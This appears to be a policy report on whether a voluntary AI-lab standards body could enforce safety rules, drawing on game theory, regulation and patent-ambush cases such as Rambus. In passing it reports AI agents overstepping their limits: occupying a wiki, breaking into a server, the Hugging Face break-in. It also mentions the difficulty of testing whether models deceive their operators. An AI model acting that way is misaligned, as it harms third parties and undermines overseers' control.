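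Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, told a conference in Amsterdam that labs could not carry on "marking your own homework" for another ten or twenty years. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would not necessarily require tests before release, but wants minimum standards of transparency, testing and accountability that apply to everybody. A standards body controls only its members, so a company can escape the rules by leaving or never joining. Clegg does not admire all regulation, though. He called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers had adapted a bill from before ChatGPT instead of pausing to ask whether they needed a different one. Hovenkamp makes a similar complaint about legislation.

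The Act at least contains what Gates is asking for. Constantin (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths*, notes that since August 2025 the Act has required companies to test their riskiest general-purpose models against attack, assess the dangers and report serious incidents. Companies that follow the related code of practice must report a cybersecurity breach within five days and serious harm within fifteen. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and restrict its availability. By late September OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents occupying a German wiki. Nobody had reported any use of the Commission's powers by then, but seven weeks is too short a time to judge them.

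Other governments want something similar. On 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

In Britain, a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

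Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the control of AI. The first two are the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and the lack of a legal right of access to models. The others concern:

- independent checks on safety claims
- controls on training, internal use and containment
- evidence of safety before release
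- mandatory incident reports
- a power to stop a company
- stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- liability and compensation
- protection for whistleblowers

SAFA and the accord would do something about several of these, including outside audits and incident reports. But an agreement among companies can't give an inspector the right to examine a lab that never signed it, or force that lab to stop.

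FINRA, the labs' own model for SAFA, may support this argument. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it. SAFA would have no such supervisor, and Austin thinks it is unlikely to get one while the administration resists any slowdown. Austin also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if the standards slowed AI development.

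Austin suspects the government could even make the accord less safe. Trump had threatened the labs with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. The morning after the signing, Ferguson revealed that the FTC was already investigating several of the signatories. In Austin's reading, the accord works like a soft waiver of antitrust law because it approves regular meetings about safety, but it leaves the administration free to punish any cooperation it dislikes. The government would then be pushing the labs to go faster.

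Roberts and Ziosi instead question whether frontier AI is ready to standardise. They examined attempts to write standards against harmful bias in large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. People disagree about what counts as fair, discrimination law differs from country to country, and making a model fairer can reduce its accuracy. A committee of engineers has no special authority to settle such questions. The models also change often and serve many purposes. The international standard on treating unwanted bias in AI does not specifically cover language models, so even a finished standard may not fit the systems people use.

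AI standards also tend to be general. A Wi-Fi standard specifies which signals a radio must send, but Roberts and Ziosi find that standards for advanced AI need further technical specifications before anyone can apply them. They conclude that the established international bodies should handle "trailing-edge" problems, where practice has settled, rather than try to "standardise the frontier". They would leave "leading-edge" technical work to newer, faster organisations that the established bodies can work with.

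SAFA could be one of those faster organisations, so this is not an argument against it as such. The harder problem is getting companies to follow what it writes. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed blamed low adoption partly on overlapping guidance from consortia and government institutes. With several documents to choose from, a company can pick the most convenient. Roberts and Ziosi do not present bias as typical of AI safety, and some questions are less contested because they are matters of fact, such as whether an agent broke into somebody's server. How much risk to accept when testing the agent is still a matter of judgement.

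### The facts in dispute

Part of this disagreement is about who has the right to decide how much danger the public should bear, and the history of standards bodies cannot settle that. Much of the rest depends on facts about incentives, hidden interests, voting, enforcement, measurement and the law.

The dispute over incentives is whether rivals gain more by following a shared safety rule or by breaking it. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, quotes Amanda Askell and her co-authors, who described the race on safety as a collective action problem: all the labs would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. If that is right, a lab could break a voluntary rule it sincerely supports. The article cites the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause training as an example of how little appeals achieve. Insurers or large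 customers might change the labs' incentives if they cared enough about the rule to punish a lab for breaking it.

Whether the founders can protect themselves, as charged, depends partly on the rules for disclosure and voting. A lab might propose a test that its unreleased model has already passed, or keep quiet about an incident that the rule ought to cover. Gomez would have less to fear if disclosure rules reliably exposed this conduct and voting rules stopped three founders from shutting everyone else out. Hovenkamp's hopes depend on the same safeguards, because without them the body would not be properly constructed.

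On enforcement, Gates, Clegg and Austin doubt that companies will discipline themselves adequately without government involvement. Hovenkamp has more confidence that members can control one another. Cases in which a private body penalised a powerful member for breaking a rule would support his view, especially if the body had no regulator backing it.

A penalty is little use, though, unless someone can establish that a company broke the rule. An inspector can check a commercial refrigerator with a thermometer, but testing whether an AI model is likely to deceive its operators is much harder, and it is unclear how far an auditor could trust a good result. Supporters of SAFA and supporters of a law both need such tests to work, since a government inspector would face the same difficulty.

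The legal dispute is about what the labs may agree to. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors how antitrust law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Contributors could treat such agreements as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The labs need no exemption for common tests and audits if existing law already allows them, and their request for a broad exemption then looks more suspicious. But if the law is unclear, fear of a lawsuit could deter even plainly useful cooperation, as Felstead warns.

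## Do rivals gain by keeping a shared rule or by breaking it?

Most of the well-known successes of standards bodies, including Wi-Fi, are compatibility standards, which firms follow because they benefit from doing so. Critics of the comparison with AI object that a firm gains by breaking a safety standard.

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, drew this distinction for standards in general by looking at externalities, the costs or benefits that one party's decision imposes on others. An ordinary externality such as pollution gives each polluter a reason to leave the cleanup to others. A network externality arises when a product becomes more useful as more people own compatible ones, and the only difficulty is coordination. Abbott and Snidal argue that these problems typically call for different mixtures of private and public governance. If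 so, the success of private consortia with radios and plugs is weak evidence that they could manage safety.

### Three games

Game theory gives a precise way to describe the difference. In the tables below, two firms choose at the same time, and each cell gives Firm 1's payoff followed by Firm 2's. The numbers are illustrative.

In a battle of the sexes game, each firm prefers its own design (A for Firm 1, B for Firm 2), but both would rather agree on one design than use different ones.

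| | Firm 2 adopts A | Firm 2 adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 adopts A | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Firm 1 adopts B | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

Once both firms have adopted A, Firm 2 would cut its payoff from 3 to 1 by switching to the design it prefers. Lewisch (1995), in *Punishment, Public Law Enforcement and the Protective State*, calls such rules self-enforcing, since nobody gains by being the only one to break them.

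*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) uses this game to model compatibility standards. The extra point a firm earns when its own design wins may come from patents, a head start or customers who already own its equipment. The firms settle the matter in a meeting if that advantage is small and fight if it is large. Makers of 56K modems sold two rival designs until they accepted a compromise that took elements from both. The backers of the Blu-ray and HD-DVD video discs each set up a consortium, and the film studios played a large part in ending that contest.

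In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by breaking the rule, whatever the other does.

| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm 1 breaches | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm 2 complies, Firm 1 earns 5 by breaching and 3 by complying. If Firm 2 breaches, Firm 1 earns 1 by breaching and nothing by complying. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so both firms breach and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had complied. Do Not Track comes close to this pattern, since a website that honored it gave up data that its competitors could go on collecting.

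An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, differs from this dilemma only in the payoff for breaking the rule alone, which is 2 instead of 5.

| | Firm 2 complies | Firm 2 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 complies | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm 1 breaches | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each firm now wants to comply if the other will. With these payoffs, a firm should comply whenever it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. Firms therefore need confidence in each other but no threat. BGPsec, an internet standard that lets networks check the path of routing messages, has roughly this structure. A network pays to deploy it right away but gets little protection until the other networks along the route adopt it too, and few have.

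The security standard BGPsec is one safety rule that isn't a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that sorts AI safety scenarios by the game they resemble, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Whether this classification fits frontier labs depends on how much a lab gains by cutting corners while its rivals don't.

### How committees compare with market races

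Firms may fail to agree even when they want to. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of choosing a compatibility standard. In a market race, firms build without consulting each other, and they coordinate if one commits and the other follows. In a committee, they negotiate before any firm makes a choice that is hard to reverse.

A simplified example shows why the results differ. Suppose each firm holds out with a probability of one half in every round. In the market, holding out means building your own design. If exactly one firm builds, the other follows it. If neither builds, they try again, but if both build, they end up with incompatible products. The firms become compatible two times in three, after an average of 1.3 rounds. In the committee, holding out only means insisting on your own design, so if both firms insist, they meet again.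 They always agree eventually, but it takes two rounds on average. If the committee had to disband after three rounds, the firms would still agree seven times in eight.

In Farrell and Saloner's actual model, the firms choose how stubborn to be, but the ranking is the same. The committee is slower but more likely to produce agreement, and it does better overall even accounting for the value of speed. They also found that a committee works better if members may commit to a design while the talks continue. Something like this happened with Wi-Fi 7, when chips went on sale before the final vote. Committees can still take a long time, and in a separate paper Farrell and Simcoe describe them as wars of attrition in which each side argues or holds out until somebody concedes.

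A safety standard usually has to get through this stage as well. The labs behind SAFA might all want a common test for dangerous capabilities but disagree about which one, since each would prefer the test its own staff developed. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, by Fearon, models agreements between states in two phases, with bargaining over the terms followed by a repeated prisoner's dilemma over compliance. Expecting a long relationship makes the terms easier to enforce, but it also gives each side a reason to bargain harder and delay, because the terms will apply for a long time. Labs that are patient enough to comply with an agreement may therefore take longer to reach one.

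A firm that commits early to a popular radio design can lead its rivals to adopt it too, but a lab that adopts an expensive safeguard early may only give its rivals an advantage.

### Why detection matters so much

Rivals have a way out of the prisoner's dilemma because they meet repeatedly. Suppose both firms comply until one discovers that the other has breached, and from then on both breach. Let *d*, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to a firm today. A patient firm has a *d* close to 1, while a firm that expects the market to look completely different next year, or expects to be out of business, has a low *d*.

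A firm that always complies earns 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1−*d*) today. Suppose instead that it breaches and its rival takes *k* periods to find out. It earns 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards:

5(1−*d*^*k*)/(1−*d*) + *d*^*k*/(1−*d*)

Compliance is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*^*k*, which rearranges to:

*d*^*k* ≥ (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5

A firm keeps the rule if it values a payoff on the day its breach would be discovered at least half as much as the same payoff today. The last column shows what a breach is worth to a firm with a discount factor of 0.8. Permanent compliance is worth 15 to that firm.

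| Periods before detection (*k*) | Lowest *d* at which compliance holds | Value of breaching if *d* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 16.8 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 21.6 |

The same firm, facing the same punishment, keeps the rule if its rival needs three periods to detect a breach and breaks it if the rival needs four. A router that departs from the Wi-Fi standard fails on its first day in a customer's home, but a lab that quietly shortens a safety test might not be found out for several model generations, if at all. A larger gain from cheating also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the payoff from breaking the rule while the rival kept it were 9, perhaps because a lab expected its lead to last, the required discount factor would rise to 0.75 with detection after one period and to 0.93 after four.

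In this model, the labs threaten to punish a cheat by abandoning the rule themselves. When the rule protects the public, carrying out that threat adds to the harm the cheat has already done to outsiders. The labs might also hesitate to carry it out, which would weaken the threat. A penalty that falls only on the cheat would be better, but somebody must have the power to impose it.

Monitoring can deter cheating even if it doesn't catch every violation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that agree to hold back their AI development and monitor each other. A country that secretly pushes ahead gets away with it only if it finishes before the other notices. If a cheat earns 5 when undetected and 1 when caught, in this example, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of being caught reaches one half. But monitoring costs money and exposes secrets, and neither side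 will accept a scheme whose burden exceeds its gain from cooperating, which is 2 here. A stricter audit could therefore deter more cheating but still drive the labs away from the agreement.

### What the labs have done

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how AI companies behave when a standard is about compatibility. Anthropic published it in November 2024 as a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Before that, a company that wanted several labs' models to use its calendar software might have had to build a connection for each one. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind and Microsoft followed that spring. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that it founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the non-profit Linux Foundation.

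Nobody had to threaten the labs to get them to support MCP, because each lab's models became more useful as more software supported it, and a lab that stayed out would have lost access to connections that others had already built. Giving the protocol away also made sense for Anthropic, since rivals are wary of building on something a competitor controls. Farrell and Simcoe describe how Xerox researchers used a standards body to give away Ethernet, the technology for wired office networks, and argue that a technology's owners can use such bodies to promise that they won't exploit their position later.

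However, the incentive to follow MCP's safety rules is weaker. Its specification tells developers to get a user's consent before a model uses a tool, because a tool may run code or expose private data. According to the same document, the protocol cannot enforce this. An application that skips the consent screen still connects, and some users may prefer it.

The labs' own safety frameworks show more directly what they expect from one another. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In announcing that version, OpenAI wrote that if this happened, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe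 harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. It would then also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. A February 2026 revision went further by separating what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful lab paused by itself, less careful ones would set the pace.

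These clauses make more sense as insurance against being the only lab to comply, which has a payoff of 0 in the tables, than as the threat in the repeated game, in which each lab keeps its safeguards for as long as its rivals do. They are weak deterrents because a rival that has cut its safeguards to move faster has little to fear from a lab that responds by cutting some of its own, and because each lab decides for itself whether the other has behaved badly enough to justify a response. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the offender is valuable because two labs that both kept it could not go on matching each other's cuts until no safeguards were left.

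OpenAI's Charter, an older statement of its principles, contains the opposite kind of promise. As Felstead quotes it, if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A lab that kept this promise would remove much of its rival's reason to rush. But OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was safety-conscious and close to success just when it had the most to lose from that judgement.

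### When a shared danger changes the game

Supporters of an agreement reply that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out the risk to the labs themselves. A factory owner can avoid the factory's smoke by living upwind, but a sufficiently bad AI accident would hurt the company that caused it and all its competitors.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, applies this argument to a decision that several labs now face, whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Each of two players gains 1 by going ahead, but each project also does expected damage *r* to both players. Conitzer considers two extremes. In the first, the dangers add up, so two projects do twice the expected damage. In the second, such projects are either all disastrous or all harmless, so a second project adds no expected damage. His payoffs give the following results.

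| Expected damage (*r*) | If the dangers add up | If a second project adds no danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both go ahead, and both gain | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both go ahead, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither goes ahead | Assurance game |

The dilemma appears only when the danger *r* is between one half and one, and only if each project adds its own danger. Below that range, the players have no reason to hold back. Above it, going ahead is foolish even for a selfish player, unless the other has already done so and a second project adds no danger. Conitzer compares this last case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but once one does, the other might as well enjoy candles too. He finds it strange that anyone would end up in this situation, and suggests that people might get into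 it by habit, after lighting smaller candles for years.

In its 2025 clause, Anthropic reasoned like the neighbour when it called its own additional risk small. That claim is plausible if the question is whether anyone can control a vastly more capable system, but much less plausible for accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, where every lab that runs a careless test creates a separate chance of harm.

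Labs may therefore also disagree about which game they are in. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives an example with different numbers. Two players who always develop unsafely earn 68 each over the whole race if nothing goes wrong, while two who always develop safely earn 59. Mutual safety is better only when the chance of losing everything through unsafe play exceeds about 13 per cent. Amodei and Huang could both calculate correctly and still want opposite rules because they estimate the danger differently.

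*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose over time how fast to improve their technology while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the risk is low, firms that start level cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is high, permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium in the main model, because a firm gains from a brief pause even if its rival never slows down. At intermediate risk, either racing or keeping pace with safety can last. In one example, where the firms are level and safety has kept up, keeping pace with safety is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.34, but neither firm can get the better outcome by slowing down alone.

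Detection matters again in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building an AI model internally and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see it. Pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. With the same profit figures and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, their formula allows a delay of about 0.6 units of time in their economic model. At a rate of 0.6, the limit falls below 0.1. The less dangerous the firms think their technology is, the sooner each must be able to see what the other is building. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators continuing access to internal AI models would shorten that delay.

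The model generously assumes that both firms know exactly where the safe limit lies. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this assumption matters a lot. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a game by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten players bought chips to prevent a catastrophe. After using up their cheap chips, players paid €1 for each further chip and got back only 5 cents, so skipping one saved 95 cents. But if the group bought too few, every player lost €15.

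| Chips needed to avoid catastrophe | Approximate value to a player of one more chip in avoiding the loss | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15, if the group is one chip short | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.50 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.75 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | €0.50 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.15 | 0% |

The middle column explains much of the result. When players knew the limit to within a few chips, one more chip was worth more than the 95 cents it cost. With a wider range, each player could reason that one chip would hardly matter, and the assurance game became a prisoner's dilemma again. The pattern is clear, though there were only ten groups in each version.

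Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a late warning could help a group avoid catastrophe. Their players began with a very uncertain limit, and halfway through some of them learned that it lay within a narrower range. A warning accurate to within 10 per cent increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. One accurate to within 30 per cent did not produce the same improvement. The researchers also note that in earlier experiments with an uncertain limit, players contributed less than they had pledged. Frontier labs don't know their limit to within 30 per cent, or agree on how to measure it. Fear of a shared disaster may lead them to sign an agreement, but it is a poor guarantee that they will keep it.

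Customers could change the payoffs by taking their business away from a lab that breaks the rule. If that reduced the gain from breaching alone from 5 to 2, the dilemma would become the assurance game. But customers can punish a careless lab only if they can switch to a more careful one, so their pressure helps to preserve a standard that most labs already follow and does less to start one. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, used trade in a similar way. *Earth stewardship* attributes part of its success to the threat of trade restrictions on countries that stayed out, a threat that becomes stronger as more countries join.

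Legal liability doesn't depend on what a rival does, so a court could make a lab pay for the harm it caused even if every other lab had been just as careless. With the payoffs used here, an expected penalty above 2 would make compliance a lab's better choice whatever its rival did, and the labs would not need to trust each other. But the expected penalty is the award multiplied by the chance of paying it. If only one breach in four led to a judgment, the award would have to exceed 8, which is more than the lab gained by cheating.

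## Can disclosure rules stop a member from hiding its interests?

Some breaches of a standards body's rules are hard to detect because members often know things that the rest of the committee does not. The best-documented example is the patent ambush, in which a member hides a relevant patent while the committee writes a standard, then demands royalties once the industry has adopted it. Lawsuits over ambushes have revealed business plans, internal emails and sworn testimony, so we know in some detail what the members hid and whether the rules exposed it.

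### Dell's false certificate

In 1992 the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA) voted on the VL-bus, a design for carrying instructions between a personal computer's processor and parts such as the hard disk and display. VESA asked its members to certify whether they had any patents that conflicted with the design, and Dell's representative certified that he knew of none. Manufacturers sold more than 1.4 million computers with the VL-bus. Dell then told some VESA members that they were infringing a patent it had obtained in 1991, according to the complaint the FTC announced in 1995.

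Before the Dell case, federal enforcers had never acted against a single company for using a standards body to impose costs on its rivals. Dell settled without admitting a violation. The final order, issued in 1996, barred it from enforcing the patent against manufacturers that used the VL-bus. Dell would also lose the right to enforce any other patent that it intentionally failed to disclose when a standards body asked.

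The FTC had two advantages that later plaintiffs lacked. Dell had given a written answer to a direct question, and there was evidence that VESA would have chosen an unpatented design if it had known. Even so, the vote was 4 to 1. Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga objected that the complaint did not allege that Dell had knowingly misled VESA. In a large company, the engineer who signs the form may not know what the patent lawyers have filed. If a rule punishes only deliberate lies, a company has some reason to keep its representative ignorant. But the majority said that its order created no general duty to search for patents.

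### Rambus's four years at JEDEC

The Rambus case depended on a feature of patent law. A patent application contains a description of the invention and a list of claims, which define what other people may not copy. The applicant can add new claims years later and keep the original filing date if the original description supports them. A company can therefore watch an industry choose a design and then write claims that cover it.

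Michael Farmwald and Mark Horowitz founded Rambus in March 1990 to license a faster type of computer memory. Their first patent application, filed that April, had a 62-page description and 150 claims, and Rambus later split it into eleven. Meanwhile, JEDEC, the standards body for computer memory, was writing its own specification for a faster chip, SDRAM, and later wrote one for its successor, DDR. The dates below come from two appeals court rulings, the Federal Circuit's *Rambus Inc. v. Infineon Technologies Ag* (2003) and the D.C. Circuit's *Rambus Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2008).

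| Date | Rambus | JEDEC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 to February 1992 | Attends a meeting as a guest, then joins | Is working on SDRAM |
| March to May 1993 | Is a member | Approves SDRAM |
| September 1993 | Discloses its first issued patent | |
| October to December 1995 | Attends its last meeting | Surveys members on features for a successor |
| June 1996 | Withdraws | |
| December 1996 | | Begins formal work on DDR |
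| February 1997 to February 1999 | Applies for the four patents it will use against Infineon | The memory committee adopts DDR in March 1998 |
| 1999 to 2000 | Demands royalties, then sues Infineon | The board approves DDR in 1999 |

Rambus wrote in its June 1992 business plan that it believed SDRAM chips already infringed some of its patent claims and that it could file more to cover them. Judge Sharon Prost quoted the plan in her partial dissent from the Federal Circuit's ruling. Rambus planned to finish the new claims that autumn and tell manufacturers by the end of the year, but it told nobody at JEDEC. Its representative, Richard Crisp, kept attending and sometimes met the company's patent lawyers after a meeting. He testified that what he saw at JEDEC was one source for the new claims, and that some were meant to cover SDRAM.

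In 1995 another JEDEC member asked Rambus about its patents, and Rambus replied that it "elects to not make a specific comment". In its resignation letter, Rambus warned that its licensing terms "may not be consistent with the terms set by standards bodies". After leaving, it kept receiving reports on the meetings from sources it called "Deep Throat" and "Secret Squirrel". By the time the case reached the D.C. Circuit, about 90 per cent of world production of this kind of memory followed the JEDEC standards.

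### Why the fraud verdict fell

When Rambus sued Infineon, a German chipmaker, Infineon accused Rambus of fraud, and a jury in Virginia agreed. The trial judge set aside the part of the verdict that concerned DDR memory. In January 2003 the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patent cases, overturned the rest by two votes to one.

The judges first had to work out what JEDEC's members were obliged to disclose. Slides shown at meetings summarised the patent policy, under which a committee could not consider a standard that called for a patented item unless it knew all the relevant technical information covered by the patent or pending patent. A manual from October 1993 required chairs to remind participants of their obligation to reveal patents that "might be involved" in the work. But the court found no document in which a member agreed to reveal anything. Infineon's own representative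 said people learned the policy by going to meetings and seeing how things were done.

Because the members behaved as though they had a duty to disclose, the majority assumed that one existed. It then read that duty narrowly:

- A member had to disclose a claim only if another company would reasonably expect to need a licence for it in order to follow the standard.
- The duty began when formal work on a particular standard began. For DDR, that was a year after Rambus attended its last meeting.
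- Members did not have to reveal plans to file or amend applications.

The majority supported this reading with JEDEC's records. More than fifty companies, including IBM, Intel and Samsung, had disclosed only sixty patents and five applications between them, which seemed too few if everyone had understood the duty to be broad. Infineon had also not disclosed an application on testing SDRAM.

The court then compared the standard with the claims Rambus had pending while it was a member and found none that a manufacturer would have needed to license to follow the standard. Several required a kind of shared wiring that SDRAM did not use. Rambus had tried to cover SDRAM while it was a member and believed its claims already did, but the majority held that a mistaken belief could not create a duty to disclose.

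The judges said that this evidence reflected badly on the company's business ethics, but they blamed JEDEC for a "staggering lack of defining details" in its policy. They said a policy had to state "what, when, how, and to whom" members must disclose. Prost thought the manual was clear enough. She argued that the phrase "might be involved" covered much more than patent claims that matched the finished standard, especially since a committee rejects some of the many proposals it considers.

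Rambus had a reasonable case on the rules. Rambus (2003) argued in its FTC filings that JEDEC encouraged disclosure but did not require it, and that any duty covered only issued patents, not applications. It noted that some representatives thought a member could stay silent if it later licensed its patents to everyone on reasonable terms. The patent Rambus disclosed in 1993 also contained essentially the same description as the applications it withheld, so JEDEC's engineers could read about the whole invention but could not see which parts Rambus would later claim.

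### Why the antitrust case fell too

The FTC sued Rambus in 2002 under antitrust law. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2004, but the five commissioners unanimously reversed him in 2006. They found that Rambus had deliberately led JEDEC's members to believe that it neither had nor was seeking patents it would enforce against their products. The commissioners wrote that Rambus knew the information would matter to JEDEC's choices and "avoided disclosure for that very reason".

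The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 order limited Rambus's royalties to 0.25 per cent of the price of SDRAM chips and 0.5 per cent for DDR, falling to zero after three years. Rambus had been charging 3.5 per cent for DDR under its existing contracts. On DDR sales of $1 billion, the order would have cut its royalties from $35 million to $5 million.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the order aside in April 2008. The FTC had argued that if Rambus had disclosed its interests, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable royalties, but it could not say which was more likely. The court was willing to assume that choosing other technologies would have meant more competition, but it did not accept that a royalty promise would have. In its view, a lawful monopolist that uses deceit to raise its price harms its customers without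 shutting out a competitor, and high royalties might even attract competing technologies.

This last argument is hard to apply to an industry that has already built its factories around one design. A competing memory technology might be cheaper, but computer makers could not adopt it without changing every part that connects to the memory. The FTC asked the Supreme Court to decide whether deception that lets a company avoid a limit on its prices counts as harm to competition, but the court declined to hear the case in 2009.

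The D.C. Circuit also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules. The FTC's case appeared to depend on a duty to disclose unfiled amendments to patent applications, but the manual contained no such duty. The judges said that a rule requiring competitors to share information they would otherwise protect as trade secrets ought to be especially clear.

European regulators took a different approach. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 9.12.2009 relating to a proceeding under Article 102* (2009) says that the Commission did not need to prove a breach of JEDEC's precise rules. It would be enough that a company had suppressed information and so distorted the committee's decision. The Commission also concluded provisionally that JEDEC's members would probably have designed around the patents, because these companies were very sensitive to cost and had alternatives.

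Rambus ended the case by offering a five-year worldwide licence, which the Commission made binding, that charged nothing for SDRAM and DDR chips and at most 1.5 per cent for the later DDR2 and DDR3 generations. The manufacturers who commented thought these rates were still too high. The Commission did not fine Rambus or find that it had broken the law, and Rambus (2009) stressed both points in its announcement. The deal came ten years after the first royalty demands and covered only future sales. By then, the chips that Rambus agreed to license for free were old technology.

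### How Qualcomm lost

In late 2001 two international organisations set up the Joint Video Team to write a standard for compressing video, later called H.264. They wanted a basic version that anyone could use without paying royalties. Qualcomm took part from as early as January 2002. It held two relevant patents, issued in 1995 and 1996, but did not disclose them before H.264 came out in May 2003. In October 2005 Qualcomm sued Broadcom for making products that followed the standard.

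The team's policy was hardly stricter than JEDEC's. A member that submitted a technical proposal had to attach a patent form, while other members were "encouraged" to disclose patents on a "best effort basis". Qualcomm argued that encouragement created no duty. In *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (2008), the Federal Circuit read "encouraged" as referring to how early a member should disclose. Qualcomm admitted that it had made no effort. The team's chairman had discussed the policy at every meeting, and the trial judge found that members, including Qualcomm, understood it to impose a duty.

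Judge Prost's Qualcomm opinion used the same test as the Rambus majority, that a member must disclose a patent that "reasonably might be necessary" to follow the standard. Qualcomm's patents were years old when work on the H.264 standard began, and its own expert testified that products using H.264 would use one of them. Most of what Rambus concealed was a plan to write patent claims, which JEDEC's policy did not cover.

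The trial judge had made the two patents unenforceable against anyone for any purpose. The Federal Circuit agreed that Qualcomm should not be able to enforce them against H.264 products, but sent the order back because it was broader than the misconduct justified. Qualcomm also had to pay Broadcom's legal fees.

Broadcom nearly missed the evidence. Qualcomm insisted throughout the lawsuit that it had not taken part in the team's work before the standard came out. The only public document Broadcom found to the contrary was a December 2002 membership list with a Qualcomm employee's email address on it. Near the end of the trial, a Qualcomm witness admitted having relevant emails. The company produced 21 that day and more than 200,000 pages of emails and other documents after the trial.

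### Rules that make silence expensive

After the Rambus verdict was overturned, standards bodies began to tighten their policies. Light Reading's *Rambus Case Clouds Standards* reported that the Optical Internetworking Forum, a consortium for fibre-optic networks, was among those trying to make members disclose their patents. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who advises consortia, doubted that even a tightly written policy would satisfy the courts. A law review note on the case, *Rambus v. Infineon*, still argued for a broad duty to disclose, because it would help technologies compete while a standard is being drafted and do little to discourage invention.

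The hold-up example from the start of this report shows how strong a rule has to be. The patent's owner could earn $5 million a year by disclosing it before the vote and $105 million by revealing it afterwards. If the only penalty for hiding the patent is losing the royalties, hiding it still earns more on average unless the chance of losing them is above 95 per cent. If a vague policy gave the owner an even chance of winning in court, hiding the patent would be worth an average of $52.5 million a year, more than ten times as much as disclosing it.

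A clear patent rule can come close to 95 per cent, because the owner has to reveal the patent to collect on it. Everyone then knows what the owner hid, and the only dispute is whether it had a duty to disclose it. The reforms that followed were meant to settle that dispute in advance.

#### VITA and prices before the vote

VITA, a trade association that writes standards for rugged computer boards, adopted one of the strictest disclosure policies in 2007. Members of a working group must make a reasonable search for patents that may become essential to the standard, disclose them, and state the highest royalty and most restrictive terms they will ask for. A member that fails to do this must license the patent free of charge. In the radio example, the owner of design A would have to name its price while design B was still available. The policy bars members from negotiating these prices together,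 because doing so could raise antitrust problems.

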